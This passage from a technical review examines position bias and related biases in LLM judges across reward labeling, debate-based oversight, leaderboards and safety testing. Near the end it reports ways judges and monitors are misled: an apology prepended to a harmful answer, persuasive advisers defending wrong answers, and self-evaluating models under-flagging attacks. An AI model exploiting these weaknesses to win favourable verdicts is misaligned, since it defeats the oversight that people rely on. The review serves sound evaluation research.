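### With human labels and without them

Removing position bias reveals what a judge prefers, which may not be what people prefer. *DIAL* treats position bias and the mismatch with human preferences as separate problems. It first estimates each judge's position effect and the judge's own score for every model. It then looks for a consensus among the judges and uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust that consensus toward human preferences.

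Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 score differences. The consensus method, in its simplest form, requires estimating only one number, how strongly human preferences follow the consensus. With n human comparisons, the expected excess log loss is about 19/(2n) for the ranking from human comparisons alone and 1/(2n) for the consensus method.

The second figure applies only if people rank the models as the judges do. If they don't, part of the error remains no matter how many human comparisons the developer collects. An adaptive version therefore uses the human data to revise the consensus. It sets the judges' weight by approximating how well each possible weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

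*DIAL* used more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, which saw every pair in both orders. In one test, the researchers kept five order-sensitive judges and showed them only 5% of the pairs in the swapped order. They then added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone. Methods without a position term then predicted human preferences worse, while methods with one stayed stable.

The combined method has the greatest advantage when human labels are scarce. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based only on human comparisons needed 800 of them before it reliably produced finite scores, while the combined method agreed well with a separate human ranking even with fewer. A simpler way of combining human comparisons with the position-adjusted consensus did about as well with 800 labels and slightly better with 3,200.

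Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fit a statistical model to pairwise verdicts and to scores that judges give to single answers, without using human labels. The model includes terms for position, length, how strictly each judge scores, and favoritism toward models from the judge's own provider.

Katoch and colleagues estimated a position effect of −0.165 on MT-Bench, which corresponds to a D of about −0.08, a slight preference for the second slot. The published 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, but the upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, because the estimate would be at the center of the interval if the limit were −0.077. The correction reversed about a tenth of the pairwise rankings. They did not compare the new ranking with human votes, so it's unclear whether these changes were improvements.

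In their data, answers from claude-v1 came second far more often than first, while those from llama-13b mostly came first. This imbalance can raise claude-v1's place on a leaderboard if the judges favor the second slot. Something similar may explain why claude-v1 lost its lead when Liu and colleagues adjusted for position, although they don't trace the cause.

Katoch and colleagues argue that randomizing the order can't eliminate such biases, but this is too strong for position. Random orders remove the average advantage of a slot, even if judges lean in different directions, though they don't fix the reduced sensitivity. Their simulations of 30 models are a better argument for adjustment. The corrected statistical model usually needed fewer comparisons to recover the true ranking, and its advantage was largest when the schedule gave some models more comparisons or different opponents.

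| Method | What it estimates besides model scores | Human comparisons needed | Main reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | each judge's sensitivity and its position, length and family effects | none, except to check the result | better prediction on four datasets, and the human ranking on MT-Bench |
| *DIAL* | each judge's own scores and position effect, then human preferences | a limited number | stable results with one-sided orders, and useful rankings from few human labels |
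| Katoch and colleagues | position, length and provider effects, and each judge's strictness | none | fewer comparisons needed in simulations |

### When the position term is wrong

All three methods assume that a judge's position effect is stable across the comparisons they analyze together. But the effect can change with the task or, as Zarei and colleagues found, with the layout of the prompt, so each combination of judge, task and layout needs its own estimate.

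Even that may not be enough if the effect varies from question to question. Imagine a judge with a D of 0.8 on half of the questions and −0.8 on the other half. The two leans cancel, so the model estimates a position effect of zero and corrects nothing. But on every question, even after averaging, the judge responds to quality only 36% as strongly as an unbiased judge would. The flip rate can reveal the problem, because on equally good answers this judge would pick the same slot twice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that chose at random.

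The position-adjusted model's estimate also depends on the form of its equation, which assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. Another judge might ignore the answers and pick the first slot in 80% of comparisons, and weigh the answers' quality properly in the other 20%. Its D is also 0.8, but averaging leaves 20% of its sensitivity, not 36%. The position-adjusted model would estimate its sensitivity at about 56% of what it shows when it does weigh the answers. Li and Ding's fitted model for batches of items depends on its equation in the same way.

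Adjustment also requires data in which the order of the models varies. If a developer always lists the new model's answers first, the developer cannot use the verdicts to separate that model's advantage from the first slot's. Swapping the order of the answers in some of the pairs solves this.

Swaps aren't strictly necessary, as *DIAL* proves. Suppose that A comes before B, B before C, and A before C, and that no pair is ever swapped. With the judge's sensitivity included in its scores, the log-odds that the first answer wins are

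- A against B: s_A − s_B + β
- B against C: s_B − s_C + β
- A against C: s_A − s_C + β

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves β. This works only if the score differences are additive. If a judge prefers A to C by more or less than its other choices imply, the model's estimate of position bias will include the discrepancy. Swapped pairs are safer because the same two answers appear in both orders.

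The same requirement causes a problem if a developer averages the two orders before fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For example, if a judge has a D of 0.8 and models A, B and C are spaced one point apart in score, then after averaging, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60%, and A beats C 72%. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two results imply 69% for the third. No set of three scores fits all of the averages exactly, even though three scores and a position term fit the original verdicts perfectly.

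### What comparisons can't separate

Favoritism toward a model family is harder to estimate than position bias because the developer can't swap which company made a model. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the judges and answerers belong to the same two families, different combinations of quality and favoritism can produce identical verdicts.

Suppose Model 1 and Judge 1 come from one company, and Model 2 and Judge 2 from another. With position and length removed, Judge 1 prefers Model 1 73% of the time, and Judge 2 prefers each model half the time. Three explanations fit equally well:

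| Model 1's true lead, in log-odds | Judge 1's favoritism toward its own family | Judge 2's favoritism toward its own family | Model 1's win rate without favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

More comparisons would make the 73% and 50% estimates more precise but would not help decide between the explanations, because the verdicts show only that the two judges' favoritism adds up to 1.

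A judge from a third family can resolve the ambiguity, given the model's assumption that this judge has no favorite here. That assumption is reasonable, but the third judge might prefer one company's style. If all the judges come from one family, even the total can't be estimated from the verdicts alone. Katoch and colleagues report a favoritism estimate of 0.411 and describe the judge as GPT-4. If GPT-4 made all the judgments, the estimate must depend on assumptions built into the fit, because GPT models that win more often may simply be better.

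*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* finds the same problem with features of individual answers, such as elaborate wording. If every answer has its own quality score, the analyst can raise the scores of all the elaborate answers and lower the judge's estimated preference for elaborate wording by the same amount without changing any predicted verdict. In 48 sets of real judgments, these alternatives fit the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

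A program will still print an estimate, because it usually contains a starting assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. When this assumption was true, adjustment helped the weaker judges. The benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and elaboration increased, and adjustment began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. Adjustment also did harm when the simulated judge was unbiased, reducing the share of the top five answers that the method found from 86% to 79%.

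The researchers suggest two ways around the problem. A developer can check the correction against at least ten answers with trusted quality labels, or present the same content in both a plain and an elaborate version. Like swapping, the second method works because it changes the feature while the quality stays the same.

Position bias itself becomes a problem when a judge almost always picks the same slot. In the In-House data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs. By the formula above, this judge would need at least 25 times as many comparisons as an unbiased one to tell two close models apart, even if it judged every pair in both orders.

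The sensitivity estimates for such judges are correspondingly poor. Three In-House judges had an estimated D above 0.9. Including position raised one judge's estimated sensitivity from 0 to 0.11 and lowered the other two judges' estimates from 0.10 and 0.03 to 0. Liu and colleagues are right that a low estimate alone doesn't prove that a judge can't recognize quality. But a judge whose verdicts almost never depend on quality is of little use even if it can recognize it. Changing the prompt or the judge will usually take less effort than collecting enough verdicts to correct the judge.

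## Which comparisons are valid when AI judges train and check other models

A comparison is valid if its result supports the claim someone wants to make from it. The same verdicts can support one claim but not another, so the right way to handle order depends on what the developer wants to know. The table covers four common uses.

| Use | Fixed order | Random order | Both orders, averaged | Fitted adjustment | Error that remains |
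|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling the better of two outputs for training | Rewards whatever tends to appear in the favored slot | Removes the tilt, but chance decides some labels | Turns those labels into ties or weaker preferences | Can restore preferences that averaging weakened | The judge's tastes and mistakes |
| Ranking several models | Can keep the new models in order but misplace the baseline | Gives a fair average | Gives a fair average with less noise per question | Helps if some models come first more often than others | The judge's tastes and the choice of baseline |
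| Testing whether a new version is safer or worse | Can create or hide a difference | Gives a fair average | Also shows which verdicts depend on order | Estimates the size of the difference better | Rare failures, and errors the judge shares with the model |
| Passing or failing one output | Makes the threshold too strict or too lenient | Makes some results a matter of luck | Exposes borderline outputs | Can move the threshold, given trusted labels | A threshold that differs from people's |

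### Labels for training

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge labels the better of two outputs and a reward model learns from the labels. The main model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models as judges. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and gave each output a probability of being the better one. The researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders into a "soft" label, such as 0.6 to 0.4.

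They also measured order effects in three sizes of judge. The table converts their results for summaries.

| Judge | Flip rate | Share of flips that favored the first slot | Net order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | 94% | 16 points |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | 9% | −17 points |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | 1% | −55 points |

People preferred summaries from a model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. Training on PaLM 2 XS's labels did almost as well, at 68%, although this judge changed its choice on more than half of the pairs when the order was swapped. Both sets of labels were averages over the two orders, so the results don't show how much averaging helped.

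Averaging the labels from both orders may not help much if the developer has plenty of pairs. The usual loss for training a reward model is linear in the label, so labels from a single random order push the model toward the same target on average, but with more noise.

A fixed order is harmless if the two outputs are random samples from the same model, because position is then unrelated to content, but it does harm when position correlates with some property of the answers. If a developer always lists a draft first and its revision second, and the judge favors the second slot, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to whatever revisions add, including length.

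Training an evaluator on randomly ordered pairs doesn't guarantee that it will be free of position bias. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested a small network that reads a language model's internal states and predicts which of two replies a person preferred. Its training pairs came in random order, yet when each test pair was shown in both orders, it picked whichever reply came first both times on 75.8% of pairs. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when the preferred reply always came second.

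The network would have been right 57.1% of the time with a random order for each pair. Averaging its win-or-lose verdicts over both orders would give about the same figure, because a verdict that flips with the order counts as half right. But Kirin combined the underlying scores, which canceled the constant preference for the first slot and raised accuracy to 64.7%. A developer who has a judge's probabilities or scores should keep them, since they may contain information about quality even when the verdict flips.

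Some newer reward models compare pairs during training, so their order effects enter the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a test with the pairs in one order and 29.6 with the order reversed. The average, 52.7, is barely better than guessing. The researchers randomized the order when they collected rewards for their own model, and its scores stayed stable when the order changed.

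In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model that at first favored the later answer moved toward choosing each position half the time during training. This is evidence only that the net order effect shrank, and the rate still varied between batches until the researchers gave less weight to position-biased results. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which rewards a judge for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

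Human labels can correct more than position bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) used a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of AI labels, and found that this trained better models than mixing the two sets.

### Debates with a weaker judge

Debate is a proposed way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. Two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Swapping the answers could greatly change an AI judge's accuracy, most of all GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but had little effect on the accuracy of humans judging debates.

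GPT-4-Turbo's confidence did not reliably show which of its verdicts depended on the order. It was less confident in those verdicts on average, but it was still more than 98% confident in about a quarter of them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to nine tasks. Judges often showed more position bias in debates than when they answered alone or questioned a single adviser. Judging both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomizing the order is enough.

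That conclusion is sound for comparing methods by average accuracy, which was their purpose. It doesn't carry over to rewarding a debater for winning a particular debate, because a flipped verdict would reward it for its position. Kenton and colleagues didn't train models on the verdicts. They also generated a new debate for each order, so their experiment can't separate the effect of order on a single debate from the effect of different arguments.

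They add that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first in their single-order runs. A judge that favors the first slot then looks more accurate than it is, as Kirin's network did. Position bias remains a concern in later work, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

### A new model always shown second

Many leaderboards compare every model with the same baseline. Suppose the baseline's answer always comes first, and the judge favors the first slot with a position effect β of 1, which makes D about 0.46. The next table gives the results for three new models.

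| New model | Quality advantage over the baseline, in log-odds | Win rate with an unbiased judge | Win rate when always second | Win rate averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 69% | 45% | 65% |
| B | 0.4 | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| C | −0.4 | 40% | 20% | 42% |

A and B are better than the baseline, but the fixed order makes all three new models appear worse than they are. Their ranking doesn't change because each has the same disadvantage. The gap between A and B is also still 0.4 in log-odds. Randomizing the order would give the same win rates as averaging over both orders, apart from chance error.

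Statistical adjustment can't correct the comparison with the baseline, because these verdicts don't separate the baseline's quality from the effect of its slot. *DIAL* stayed stable in tests as the share of swapped pairs fell to zero, but those tests compared each model with many others. Here the new models are never compared with each other, so the developer has to swap some pairs to estimate the slot effect, β.

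Position bias can also change the ranking of the new models if their strengths are distributed differently across questions. Suppose Model M is far better than the baseline on 60% of questions and far worse on the rest, so it wins 60% of the time in either slot. Model N is slightly better on every question, and an unbiased judge would pick it 65% of the time. If the judge favors the first answer and N's answer is always shown second, N wins only 41% of the time and ranks below M.

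Averaging both orders gives N 62% and restores its lead. But if β were 2, N would average only 57% and stay behind, because averaging shrinks small advantages (multiplying very small ones by 1 − D²) and leaves very large ones almost unchanged.

Ballots that list incumbents first have the same layout, with the incumbent as the baseline. Challengers in different districts may have a similar handicap, so we could still compare how well each did against an incumbent. But an election decides whether the challenger beats the incumbent, and the fixed order distorts that comparison.

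Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 42* still required incumbents to be listed first in state elections in January 2026. CommonWealth Beacon's *Incumbent First Law Is Unique to Massachusetts* says that no other state does this. A federal court upheld the rule a year after California's Supreme Court had rejected a similar one. The federal court found the evidence of an advantage less convincing than the California court had, and it accepted the state's interest in informing voters about incumbents. But the ballot already labels incumbents "candidate for re-election", which the California court had given as an alternative to listing them first. A 2023 bill, Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 3516*, would have replaced the rule with a random order and removed the label.

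### Rankings after the order is balanced

Judging each pair of answers in both orders doesn't make a ranking independent of the baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models in both orders, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. One reason is that the judge's preferences were not always transitive. It sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. These cycles were more common when verdicts depended on order, but they also occurred when verdicts did not.

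Xu and colleagues got a ranking closer to people's by having every model face every other. This requires many comparisons, so they also tested a tournament that matches a new model with opponents near its own level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model faces about five opponents instead of 19, and the results were nearly the same.

A very strong baseline can also waste comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested 22 baselines in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so those questions gave no information about how the others ranked. Middling models made better baselines. Always putting the baseline in the judge's favored slot has much the same effect as choosing a stronger baseline, so it can waste questions too.

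A judge with a high flip rate doesn't necessarily rank models badly. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly on close pairs, and overall measures of bias only weakly predicted how well a judge's ranking matched people's. The researchers caution that this doesn't make the bias harmless. The judge may still be unable to tell which of two models ranked next to each other is better.

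Judges can also rank several answers at once. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), five judges each ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions, producing 15,000 rankings. Answers were ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on their position in the list, compared with 20% if position made no difference. Shuffling the answers before each ranking spreads an effect this small almost evenly among the models.

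### Whether a new version is safer or worse

Order effects can be large when judges compare safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 judges compare 2,303 pairs of answers and pick the safer one in each, or call a tie. The prompts covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The table shows the effect of position for eight judges, first when the two answers were identical and then when they came from different models. A positive number means the judge favored the answer in the first slot.

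| Judge | Identical answers, net preference | Different models, shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64 points | 4 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 points | 18 points |
| Command R | −36 points | 0 points |
| Command R Plus | 0 points | 13 points |
| GPT-4o | 0 points | −15 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 point | −23 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 point | −16 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 points | −29 points |

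These judges are old, but the results show that a test for position bias can miss it if both answers are identical. GPT-4o showed no bias on such a test, probably because it scores identical answers as a tie, but its win rates on real pairs shifted by 15 points. A test for order effects is more likely to reveal this bias if it uses the kind of pairs that the judge will compare.

If Claude 3 Haiku always saw the new version second, an equally safe new version could appear to win by a wide margin, and a slightly less safe one could look like an improvement. If the order were randomized for each of 500 prompts, the typical error in the average would be less than one point.

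But the average win rate can be the wrong measure for safety. If a new version is much worse on 1% of prompts and equal on the rest, even a perfect judge would give it a win rate of 49.5%. The developer has to find those prompts, so each verdict matters. Judging each pair of responses in both orders shows which verdicts are unreliable, so people can review them.

Another option is to compare each of the old and new versions with the same third model, always in the same slot. Much of the position effect then cancels, as it does between new models on a leaderboard, but only if the judge and prompt stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges had less position bias but still had some. Upgrading the judge between two tests can therefore look like a change in the model.

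A changing order effect misled Kirin. When the preferred reply always came first, the network's measured accuracy rose from 83.3% to 95.2% after the second round of training, then fell to 62.4% by the fifth. Kirin first attributed this pattern to the training schedule. But when the replies were scored in both orders, accuracy rose slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%, so the measured drop came from the network losing its preference for the first slot.

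When people and AI judges both grade the outputs, a statistical model fitted to their grades can estimate both the difference between versions and the graders' biases. The UK AI Security Institute proposes such a model in *Skewed Score*.

### Passing or failing one output

A judge that grades a single answer has no second answer to swap it with, so the developer can instead rotate the order in which the rubric lists the scores. The developer can also grade each output in a separate prompt so that earlier outputs don't influence the grade.

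Lee and colleagues also tested this kind of grading for training. PaLM 2 XS rated single outputs from 1 to 10, and its ratings served directly as rewards. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over summaries from a model trained on the same judge's pairwise comparisons. Rating one output at a time avoids position bias, which may have helped, but the method also omitted the separate reward model, which can become less accurate as the main model changes.

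Some pass-or-fail tests do use pairs, passing an output if it does well enough against a reference answer. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes a tool that judges both orders and lets the developer set the score needed to pass, with 0.5 as an example. At a threshold of 0.5, every flip passes if flips count as half a win and a score equal to the threshold passes. For a safety test, the developer should decide in advance that flips fail or go to a person.

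If the reference answer always appears in the slot the judge favors, every output faces a harder test. The outputs may still be ranked in the same order, but some will wrongly fail. The developer could compensate by moving the passing threshold, but would need trusted labels to know how far.

### Judges that are consistent but wrong

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of a harmful answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked judges to compare the two versions. After averaging both orders, GPT-4 Turbo still favored the apologetic version by 97 points. Averaging both orders therefore can't stop a safety test from favoring a new model version that apologizes more but is just as harmful. When the judges compared different models' answers, their agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71%, and the judges that agreed most were not always the hardest to mislead.

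A persuasive model can mislead a judge too. When Kenton and colleagues let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, judges were about as convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right.

In *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, judges agreed less with people on hard cases than on easy ones but were often as consistent across orders. This differs from the result in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, perhaps because a translation can be hard to assess even when one version is clearly better. A judge that lacks the necessary knowledge may make the same mistake in both orders.

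The risk is greater when a model checks itself or a close relative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this as a conflict of interest in safety testing, and *RADAR* (2025) reports that models evaluating themselves were less likely to label attacks as unsafe. Self-preference matters less when both answers come from the same model, a point *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) makes about training on AI feedback. But the judge can still reward errors it shares with that model.

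A panel of judges helps if its members make different errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus by majority vote, partly because the first two were biased toward opposite slots. The panel was less sensitive to position than most single judges, but some bias remained. That makes sense, because Command R Plus decides the result when the other two judges' biases cancel out, and it is biased toward the first slot. Asking one judge repeatedly helps less, since Yang, Hou and Yang found that extra votes add little when their errors are correlated.

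### The cost of judging both orders

Judging both orders doubles the number of judgments per pair. To estimate an overall win rate, the developer may do better to use the extra judgments on new questions. With 100 judgments, the imaginary Judge 1 can compare 100 pairs once each in random order, or 50 pairs in both orders. Even though this judge flips on 40% of pairs, the typical error in the win rate is 4.9 points with 100 pairs and 5.3 points with 50. If two models are about equal, judging both orders gives the more precise win rate only when the flip rate is above 50%. These comparisons assume that new questions are easy to get. If the set of questions is fixed, judging both orders reduces the error.

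The benefit of correcting for order also depends on the judge. *LCES* (2025) used pairwise comparisons to grade essays and measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one set of essays, the correction raised agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, a very inconsistent judge, but lowered it slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.648 to 0.645.

Extra judgments are easier to justify when one wrong verdict could be serious. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Suppose a judge compares each pair from a safety test in both orders, people review every flip, and a human label costs ten times as much as an AI judgment. Zarei and colleagues found flip rates from 24% to 53% when judges had to choose a winner. At those rates, the process would cost 44% to 73% as much as having people label every pair. The reviewers would also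 need to check a random sample of the consistent verdicts, because reviewing only the flips would miss every pair that the judge got wrong in both orders.
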